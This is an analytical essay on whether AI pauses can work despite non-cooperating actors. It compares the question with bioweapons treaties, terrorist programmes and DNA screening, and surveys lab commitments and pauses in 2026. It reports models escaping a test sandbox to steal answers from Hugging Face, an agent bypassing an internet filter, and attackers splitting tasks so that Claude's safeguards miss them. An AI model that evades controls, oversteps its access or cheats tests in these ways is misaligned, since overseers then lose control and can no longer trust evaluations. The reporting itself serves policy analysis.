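Public sources suggest that 23 states definitely, probably or possibly had a biological weapons programme in the century after 1915. The number of active programmes rose from none in 1920 to a peak of as many as eight in 1990, fifteen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect. These counts are uncertain because the programmes were secret and governments sometimes accused their enemies on thin evidence.

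The dates do not suggest that the treaty caused many states to stop. Teaching material from ATSU, an American medical university, lists three programmes that began in or after the year the treaty took effect: Iraq's in 1975, Iran's in 1984 and South Africa's in the mid-1980s. Among the earlier programmes, France's ended with the German occupation in 1940, Germany's and Japan's with defeat in 1945, and Britain's and Canada's soon after the war. The United States gave up its weapons before the treaty opened for signature.

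The number of biological weapons programmes seems to have fallen since 1990. The Center for the Study of Weapons of Mass Destruction (2021), at the US National Defense University, noted in slides on the UN's website that no public reporting described a large programme in any country. Several events unconnected with the treaty help explain the decline. The Soviet Union collapsed, apartheid ended in South Africa, and Iraq lost a war and had to admit UN inspectors, who uncovered its programme despite a determined effort to hide it. Biological weapons are also hard to aim and can infect the attacker's own side, so many governments probably never wanted them much.

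The treaty gave Western leaders a legal basis for confronting Gorbachev and Yeltsin, and it forced violators to keep their programmes secret, which made the weapons less useful. It may also have deterred some states from starting a programme, though nobody can count them. The treaty helped make these weapons rare today, but probably less than military defeat, political collapse and the weapons' own drawbacks did.

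An AI agreement without inspections could have the same weakness as the treaty. It could restrain governments that had little interest in cheating, but a determined government could sign it and continue the banned work for years, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Terrorists cannot join the convention, but its members must prohibit biological weapons on their own territory. Relatively few terrorist groups have shown interest in these weapons, and the worst known attacks were small by the standards of war. In 1984 a religious cult in Oregon sickened 751 people by contaminating salad bars, and in 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five Americans. The FBI attributed the letters to a government microbiologist who had legitimate access to the bacteria.

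Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, is the clearest example of a group that a public call could not have persuaded. It had plenty of money, technically trained members and a religious status that protected it from state interference. In 1993 it tried to spread anthrax from the top of a building in Tokyo. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, partly because the cult had only a harmless strain used in vaccines, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting Al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. The cult's chemical weapons were more effective. In 1995 its members released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing at least twelve people and injuring thousands.

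Aum's failure shows that a group can be determined to use biological weapons and still be far from able to make them. Relying on that inability is dangerous, because Aum switched to a weapon it could make. If AI gave such a group the ability it lacked, its members would already be willing to use the weapons.

### The al-Qaeda memo

The best-documented case of a warning that backfired is al-Qaeda's interest in biological and chemical weapons. After American-led forces drove the Taliban from Kabul in 2001, the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers there that had reportedly come from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One contained a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy. Al-Zawahiri, who had been reading about these weapons, wrote that al-Qaeda had noticed them only "when the enemy drew our attention to them" by repeatedly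 expressing concern about how easy they were to make.

He did not name the enemy's spokesman. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests he meant William Cohen, then the American defence secretary, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997 and said that the same amount of anthrax could kill half the population of Washington. A photograph of Cohen with the bag was allegedly also found in Afghanistan.

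Al-Qaeda began its biological programme in May 1999, a month after the message, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. The first scientist it recruited failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and al-Zawahiri dismissed him. His replacement worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the group abandoned it during the invasion of late 2001. The programme never produced a usable weapon.

The message is unusually good evidence that at least one senior terrorist believed public warnings had drawn his attention to a new weapon. Al-Zawahiri was writing privately to a colleague, so he had no obvious reason to mislead outsiders, and the group acted soon afterwards.

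Al-Zawahiri's message to Atef does not show that the warnings created his wish to kill large numbers of people, or that al-Qaeda would never have considered such weapons without them. The group's formal structure had included a committee on weapons of mass destruction since the early 1990s, and bin Laden had called acquiring them a religious duty in 1998. Harmouch (2026) traces the programmes to a longstanding ambition. The former CIA director George Tenet dated al-Qaeda's interest to Aum's subway attack. The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* suggests that frustration with a stalled nuclear programme may also have played a part. Al-Zawahiri may also have overstated the role of the warnings, since he wanted Atef's support and the enemy's fear made the weapons seem worth pursuing.

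Most plausibly, the warnings helped al-Qaeda choose a means to an end it already had. We can't tell from a single message how often this happens. Millions of people could have seen Cohen's bag of sugar, and those who weren't influenced by it left no memo for a journalist to find. Cohen's warning may also have helped by persuading officials to prepare for an attack.

The claim that the weapons were easy to make seems to be what caught al-Zawahiri's attention. Advocates of a pause on AI can explain why a technology is dangerous without adding that anyone could use it to kill thousands, but those who want the public to act are tempted to add it. According to Patrick and Barton, Dario Amodei told the US Senate in 2023 that AI might enable unskilled people to carry out large-scale biological attacks within two to three years. Legislators needed to know about such a risk, but al-Zawahiri had taken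 much the same message from his enemies.

Al-Qaeda overestimated how easy the work would be, so the warning did little harm. If AI makes such weapons easier to build, the next group to act on a similar warning may get further.

### When suppliers refuse

Al-Qaeda's anthrax programme failed largely because other people would not help it. The group tried to recruit scientists in Pakistan and Indonesia who had access to collections of microbes, but mostly failed. When its second specialist tried to restart the work in Indonesia, a microbiologist related to one of the group's allies refused his request for help.

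The refusal denied al-Qaeda something it needed, even though the group's aims had not changed and it had promised nothing. This is the most direct evidence so far that malicious actors can lose something when responsible people hold back. Al-Qaeda's lack of money also mattered, because a better-funded group might have found someone else.

Suppliers have not always been careful. In the 1980s, an American collection of microbes sold anthrax and other dangerous bacteria to Iraq with the US government's approval. The buyers claimed they needed them for medical research. A single sale to the wrong customer may do lasting damage, because bacteria multiply and the buyer can grow more without ordering again.

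### Screening DNA orders

Biologists can now often order DNA instead of getting a sample from a collection. They send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and mails it to them. This has greatly accelerated legitimate research, but it could also provide material for a dangerous virus to someone who has no access to the virus.

Many companies therefore screen their orders by checking who the customer is and comparing the requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and toxins. If an order looks suspicious, an employee can ask what the DNA is for, refuse the order or alert the authorities. Screening began as a voluntary practice. In 2009 several leading companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed to a common standard. The consortium has estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's commercial capacity, though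 this is the industry's own figure and doesn't measure how well each company screens. Published tests have found that suppliers often fail to catch orders they should flag.

Governments have been slow to make screening compulsory. A White House framework of April 2024 sought to make federally funded researchers buy only from companies that screen, and the National Institutes of Health announced similar requirements that October. Because these rules depend on federal funding, they don't cover someone spending his own money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. Britain published voluntary guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed legal duties for suppliers as part of a Biotech Act, which needed approval from the European Parliament and member states.

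Screening costs money and delays orders, so when it is voluntary, a company that skips it can be cheaper and faster than its rivals. To see how much the weakest supplier matters, suppose twenty companies each catch 95% of dangerous orders.

| Arrangement | Chance that a determined buyer succeeds |
|---|---|
| He can try every company, and a refusal has no consequences | 64% |
| The first refusal leads to a warning to all the other companies | 5% |
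| One company does not screen, and he knows which | 100% |

The 64% figure holds only if the companies make their mistakes independently. If they all use the same list of dangerous sequences, an order that gets past one may get past the rest, and trying more companies helps the buyer less. Success also means only that the buyer receives the DNA, and he would still need considerable skill to do harm with it.

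The second row shows how suppliers can protect each other by sharing information. The third shows why screening by 80% of the market offers less protection than the figure suggests: malicious customers don't choose suppliers at random, but look for one that doesn't check. Partial screening still stops careless or ignorant buyers, and it may push careful ones towards suppliers they know or trust less.

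Laboratories can also buy benchtop machines that make short pieces of DNA. If these machines become more powerful, a buyer could avoid suppliers' screening unless the manufacturer builds screening into the machine.

The Soviet Union shows the limits of controlling supply. It had its own scientists and factories, its trade ministry secretly bought equipment abroad, and the KGB acquired exotic strains. A small group usually has to find someone to sell it what a rich state can make for itself.

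### How far the comparison with AI holds

Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, argued for the comparison with biological weapons in *Treat AI Like a Biological Weapon, Not a Nuclear One*, written soon after the institute's 2023 letter. She argued that countries raced to build nuclear weapons, and that the bombs and later accidents frightened the public away from a useful source of energy. By contrast, the superpowers recognised that biological weapons were "uncontrollable, yet highly accessible" and agreed to ban them. In her view, the ban gave researchers time to develop biology responsibly, under rules that still allowed them to produce a Covid-19 vaccine at unprecedented speed.

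Javorsky's account of the treaty is too generous. She describes it as a pause in the biological arms race, but the Soviet Union, one of the two main competitors, did not pause. She does not mention the Soviet programme, which a critic of a pause would raise first. She is more convincing about ordinary biotechnology, where companies innovate profitably under strict safety rules. That example supports regulating AI, which even some opponents of the 2023 letter favoured, more than it supports halting AI development.

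The two fields also differ in how much those who exercise restraint give up. Governments that gave up biological weapons lost an unreliable weapon that nobody could sell, and a DNA company that screens its orders turns away very few of them. An AI developer that pauses gives up improvements to its main product. In that respect, DNA screening resembles an AI company's refusal to help with dangerous requests more than it resembles a pause.

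The ease of copying AI models matters even more. A DNA company handles each order separately and can refuse the next one. An AI company that runs its model on its own computers also handles every request, so it can block or report users, although they may find ways around its safeguards. The developer of an open-weight model cannot refuse users or recall the model after releasing it. This resembles the sale of living bacteria to Iraq, except that growing bacteria into a weapon takes skill and equipment, while copying a file does not.

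There may be fewer suppliers of frontier models than of DNA, which should make restraint easier to organise. But one careless supplier does more damage in AI. A DNA company that doesn't screen orders helps only the customers who find it, while a developer that publishes a dangerous model makes it available to everyone at once, including people who wouldn't have looked for a supplier.

Training a frontier AI model is easier to detect than making biological weapons. A germ weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant, and Smithson notes that such buildings have few distinctive features for satellites to spot. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which sellers can withhold. Running a finished model needs far fewer chips and is much harder to notice.

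AI could also make controls on DNA orders more important. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, brought together more than 50 experts. The resulting report, *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), records their concern that general-purpose models could help unskilled people and that specialised design tools could help experts attempt more. They were unsure how large either effect was. Biology depends on practical skill that is hard to learn from text, and one participant complained that research influencing policy in 2025 had tested models created in 2022.

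That uncertainty is a reason to value DNA screening, because screening doesn't depend on which model a buyer used or whether its developer had agreed to pause. Someone with a stolen or open-weight model would still need to get physical material, and a supplier could refuse the order.

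## How AI developers and governments answered calls to pause

Hardly any AI developers stopped development before the summer of 2026, and the pauses since then have been short and partial. Critics of a pause, however, assume that cooperative developers would stop and only the others would continue.

### No pause in 2023

Nobody has reported that a leading laboratory stopped training because of the Future of Life Institute's letter. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in April 2023 that his company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was describing its existing plans. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, that July.

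This means nobody tested Ackman's prediction that the bad guys would use a pause to catch up. It doesn't prove that there were no cooperative developers, since none had any assurance in 2023 that its main rivals would stop too.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, later gave a reason for continuing development that did not involve malicious actors. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that a pause had "made little sense" in 2023 because developers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year had little ability to deceive people or act on their own, so he thought researchers could have learned little from them about controlling more dangerous ones. He wrote this three years later, and his company also had commercial reasons not to stop.

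### Promises that cost less than a pause

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. None of the commitments was to pause development, so the companies' record shows only whether they keep easier promises when nobody punishes them for breaking them.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to search its models for dangerous behaviour. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83% and Apple lowest with 13%.

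The companies scored much worse on protecting their model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. This commitment matters most for malicious actors, because stealing the weights amounts to stealing the model. But companies have good reason to keep their security private, most had not promised to publish evidence, and some hardly develop their own models. The 17% therefore measures disclosure at least as much as protection. High scores are also ambiguous, because a company may have been doing the work before it made any commitment.

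At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China, came closer to promising a pause. They agreed to define the level at which a model's risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve policies that companies had published by then against 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The grades covered the written policies, not the companies' conduct. Nearly all the policies failed to state a capability level at which the company would pause development, which makes it hard to tell whether a company has broken a promise to stop.

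### Changes of mind in 2025 and early 2026

Geoffrey Hinton refused to sign the 2023 letter because he believed China would not stop and nobody could verify compliance. Two months later he signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which did not call for a pause. In October 2025 he signed the Future of Life Institute's call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Soon afterwards, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported over 50,000 signatories.

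Hinton had called a pause "utterly unrealistic", so his signature is a real change. He may still have worried about China or verification, since a person can want a worldwide prohibition and doubt that governments will achieve it.

The institute published a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside that statement. About 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The result is a poor measure of support for a pause that only some countries join, because respondents could have assumed that everybody would stop. They might answer very differently if asked whether America should stop while China continued.

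Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

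The old policy required Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals did. Under the new one, it might carry on if its rivals do. Scott Alexander had assumed that the companies most concerned about safety were the most likely to obey a call to pause, but Anthropic's retreat suggests that this holds only while they feel able to. Anthropic, a cooperative developer, changed its behaviour because it expected its rivals to keep refusing to pause, although they had done nothing new.

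### The employees' letter of July 2026

By June, Anthropic had proposed that the leading companies find a coordinated way to pause, and had said it would be good for the world "to have the option", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* (2026).

The subject became more urgent in July, when some of OpenAI's models escaped from a closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. On 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the incident, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". On the first day 1,134 people signed it, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington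 for a way to slow AI*.

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of slowing AI development, so that a pause would be possible later. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause".

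*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, quotes the letter as saying that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. The Next Web took the letter as an admission that no company or country would slow down alone. The letter's milder wording proved accurate, because both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training later that year without waiting for anyone else.

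Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, the tools that the signatories requested would not be enough without penalties. Reliable inspection might be enough in an assurance game, where each company would prefer to slow down if the others did. Altman told reporters that slowing down as models became more capable was "in everyone's interest", but that is true in both games, so his remark does not show which one the companies are in.

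The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American laboratories slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, said of the signatories: "It is their company. They could just stop." Most of them were employees without the power to stop their company's work, though Amodei had that power. Nolan, citing experts, gives the usual answer that a company stopping alone would fall behind less cautious rivals. People who wanted to make a pause possible were therefore relying on the same argument that critics make against one.

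### Amodei's essay and the governments' replies

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. He had been much more pessimistic about restraint in January, when he argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if companies in democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and said he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, thezvi summed this up as a claim that others would "go ahead regardless", and complained that it ruled out doing very much.

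Two things had changed Amodei's mind by September. The first was recursive self-improvement. AI systems were doing more and more of the work of building their successors, and he thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that in six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) could take over much of the internet.

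Amodei had changed his view of the danger more than his view of China, and his essay still called for stronger controls on chip exports to China and action against Chinese laboratories that distil American models. Chen's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI* reports that he told CBS the "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well. To get around this, he proposed starting with steps that don't need China's agreement. Anthropic would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, and their governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. His call was weaker than the 2023 letter, since he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

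The other companies responded, and within nine hours all four of the biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. However, an endorsement does not by itself commit a company to slowing down, and a joint slowdown might be illegal because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. By November, lawyers were offering guidance on the problem, including *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026).

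President Trump refused, saying the day after the essay appeared that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger and that he wanted to stay ahead of China "because whoever wins AI wins". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" meant to hold back China's development and exclude it from AI governance. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* attributes the phrase to Xi Jinping, but Chen's report traces it to an editorial, which is weaker evidence than a statement by Xi of what the Chinese government would do.

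According to the editorial, Soviet officials distrusted Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, even though it made no demands of them. Amodei called for both a slowdown and measures against Chinese laboratories in the same essay, so a Chinese reader could reasonably see it as hostile. A call meant for both a rival state and one's own government may have to leave such demands to a separate document.

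Both governments did more in the following weeks than their first replies suggested. Reuters reported that after Trump and Xi met in late September, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The essay probably didn't prompt these steps, because the two governments were already planning by 14 September to discuss the risks of frontier AI, according to Chen's sources.

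On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. The auditor is an improvement on the 2023 commitments, which had no way to check whether companies kept them. But the accord is voluntary and does not require anyone to slow down.

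### What made companies stop

Companies stopped some of their work in 2026, mostly for reasons that had little to do with open letters. The American government caused two of the earliest interruptions. Nolan reports that Anthropic suspended access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided that it had similar capabilities.

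OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) attributes the September pause to an incident on 20 September, when an agent bypassed an internet filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. AP linked the same pause to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. In both accounts, the pause followed a security failure. Altman had endorsed Amodei's essay eight days before the incident, which may have made continuing more embarrassing, but the security failure would explain the pause on its own.

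Anthropic's delay in November is harder to classify. The company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that, according to Amodei, the company wanted time to protect the weights and improve the model's alignment, and no incident had prompted the decision.

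| What stopped in 2026 | Reason the company or reporters gave | Kind of cause |
|---|---|---|
| Access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, several weeks | Export controls | Law |
| Full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Officials' concern about its capabilities | Government pressure |
| Part of OpenAI's training, two weeks in August | The attack on Hugging Face | Incident |
| Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models, from September | Agents that evaded controls or probed government sites | Incident |
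| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November to January | Higher standards of security and alignment | The company's own judgement |

Only the last row describes a pause that a call could have caused, and the man who made that call also ran the company that paused. The delay came after his essay and followed its reasoning. It is better evidence that a developer's own leader can persuade it to pause than that an outsider can.

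The pause also set Anthropic back, though not by much. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If Chinese developers kept up their usual speed, six weeks would use between 12% and 23% of a lead of that size. The actual loss is probably smaller, since smaller research projects at Anthropic continued and would make up for some of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

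Anthropic used the six-week gap in training to move dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights harder to steal. These measures would hinder even a thief who had never heard of Amodei's essay. The gap itself would affect criminals less directly and only months later, when a stronger model reached the market six weeks late.

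### Whether the companies meant it

Sceptics linked Anthropic's new caution to its stock market listing. The company listed its shares on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a listing. Amodei announced the delay eleven days later. Karpf (2026) had already pointed out in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, that the company calling for a slower race was winning it and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Others accused the large laboratories of seeking rules that would keep smaller competitors out.

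Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the most detailed case against the delay. Outsiders never saw the original start date for the training and will not see the new one, and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. The company had already listed a delay of "more than a month" among the business risks in its prospectus of 26 October. Its products still came out on time. Claude Opus 5.5 was released ten days after the September essay, and two more models followed ten days before the shares began trading.

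The same article concedes that the prospectus supports both readings. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so Anthropic very probably did postpone something. The article also mentions that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay was reported, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence about the essay. Anthropic had made a larger sacrifice earlier in the year, with much less publicity, when it held back its Mythos model from February to June. Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months as a result.

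The sacrifices would still be useful if the motives were selfish, since a company that protects its weights to impress investors still protects them. Motives matter more for predicting what a company will do when it has more to lose from restraint, and Anthropic's policy change in February is a better guide to that than its essays. The independent evaluators could help establish whether a pause is real, provided they are free to publish what they see.

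Amodei's later proposals would apply only to frontier companies and exempt smaller firms, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. This weakens the charge that large companies want to shut out small ones, but today's leaders would still have an advantage if a smaller firm had to meet the rules just as it began to catch up.

### From voluntary restraint to law

In his essay of 30 November, Amodei accepted part of the critics' argument. He wrote that self-regulation was not enough because a single company that refused to comply could endanger the public. He wanted the American government to require risk assessments and outside tests, and to have the power to block dangerous training. Under his proposal, a company would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build its successor. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself as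 an experiment.

This would bind a reckless American company, the easiest kind of non-complier to reach, but would do little about a foreign state. Amodei still considered a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagreed about what China would do. He works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts, and wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He argues that a pause that required sacrifice would show China that America was serious, and so improve the chances of an agreement to slow down together. If China proved determined to race anyway, he thinks America should resume as slowly as it could without losing. He thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough, because making superintelligence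 safe will take many years, far longer than any American lead.

His plan treats China as a player in an assurance game that might stop if it believed the other side had stopped. The *Global Times* editorial is some evidence against him, but it responded to an essay in favor of export controls that included no offer to halt. Nobody has yet tried the signal he proposes. The Soviet reaction to Nixon's renunciation suggests that it would fail without inspections.

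OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In it, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. They suggested that companies track progress with a shared measure, perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI decided to publish its own results, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*.

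A common measure would make it easier to write a rule that applies to everyone. It would also show each developer how close its rivals were. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. A rival outside the agreement could learn the same thing from published scores without giving anything up.

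## What those who ignore a pause would still depend on

OpenAI and Anthropic, which stopped some of their training in 2026, make models that other people rent and copy, and might steal. Outsiders who depend on such companies for their AI, as a gang of extortionists probably would, will eventually progress more slowly when the companies stop, even if they oppose a pause. An outsider that can train its own models, more likely a laboratory with its own data centre, gets more time to catch up.

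### Criminals, spies and terrorists

In September 2025 Anthropic caught hackers using its model Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the hackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms and divided the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. Only a handful of the intrusions succeeded, and Claude sometimes invented results, such as login details that didn't work.

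The hackers wrote their own software to coordinate the attack, but otherwise relied overwhelmingly on free hacking tools that anyone can download. Even with a government's backing, they chose to use an American company's model.

Criminals also use AI models built by companies such as Anthropic. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills selling ransomware written by AI. Anthropic later studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

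Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in which malicious actors rented or stole access to models that others had trained. Russian spies used AI to rebuild their malware automatically whenever security software recognised it. Criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless it is paid, stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A Chinese studio ran fake dating apps with more than 4,700 AI personas, splitting the work between models from several companies.

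That is good evidence that spies and criminals use AI that others built, but it can't show how many have alternatives. Anthropic sees only what people do with Claude. Its records don't include people who run open-weight models on their own computers, and wouldn't include anyone who had trained a model in secret. Anthropic's list of the kinds of actors it caught doesn't include terrorist groups, so there is even less evidence about them. The main reason to think they don't train their own frontier models is the expense.

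At first, a pause in training would not cut off any of these people's access, because the Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models they used were already on sale and would have stayed on sale. Anthropic can ban an account or require proof of identity without a pause, but a banned customer may turn to another company or to an open-weight model.

Misuse could grow even if the models didn't improve. GTG-1002 mostly contributed the software that connected Claude to ordinary tools, and by 2026 anyone could download free programs that did much of the same work. So a pause would limit which new models these groups could get, but they might still get better at using the ones they had.

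### How far rivals trail

The AI that criminals can get next depends partly on open-weight models, and Chinese companies make most of the best ones. Several organisations have measured how far these models trail the strongest closed models, which users can access only through the developer. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score and estimates how long ago the best closed model reached the open-weight model's score.

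| Comparison | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability, to October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open-weight behind closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Chinese behind American models, general ability, since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested two open-weight models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released through most of 2025. The stronger model was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released in June 2026. On the short tasks, it did about as well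 as Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also had nobody defending them, unlike many real ones. Safeguards barely affected the results, as only one model refused a few tasks and the testers got past this by asking again. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release but well below the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind.

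Someone who wants to attack a hospital's computers therefore has to wait roughly half a year for a model that matches today's best and has no working safeguards. An attacker with only a home computer may have to wait longer. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year.

### Copying from a stronger model

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of secretly training their models on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million of those exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

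The September report accuses seven Chinese companies and gives much larger numbers. Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, and believes Alibaba used them to train three versions of its Qwen models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, and saved the answers as training data. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude.

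These accusations come from a competitor that favours tighter export controls on China, and they rest on account records that outsiders can't inspect. Fortune (2026) also questioned where standard industry practice begins, since distillation is an ordinary way to train models. Anthropic agrees that distillation is ordinary but objects to the fake accounts and the lack of permission. Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges measures how much material the companies collected, not how much it improved their models.

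In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho tried to estimate how much developers gain from distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Developers have transferred much of the reasoning ability of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, to smaller models using about four billion tokens, the fragments of words that models process. MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude. Ho's weak guess is that distillation lets a company reach broadly similar abilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

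Smaller copies also lose ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a copy with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Ho suspects that distilled models do better on well-known tests than in general use, so the lags in the table may be too short. He also thinks that copying answers can't fully replace the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

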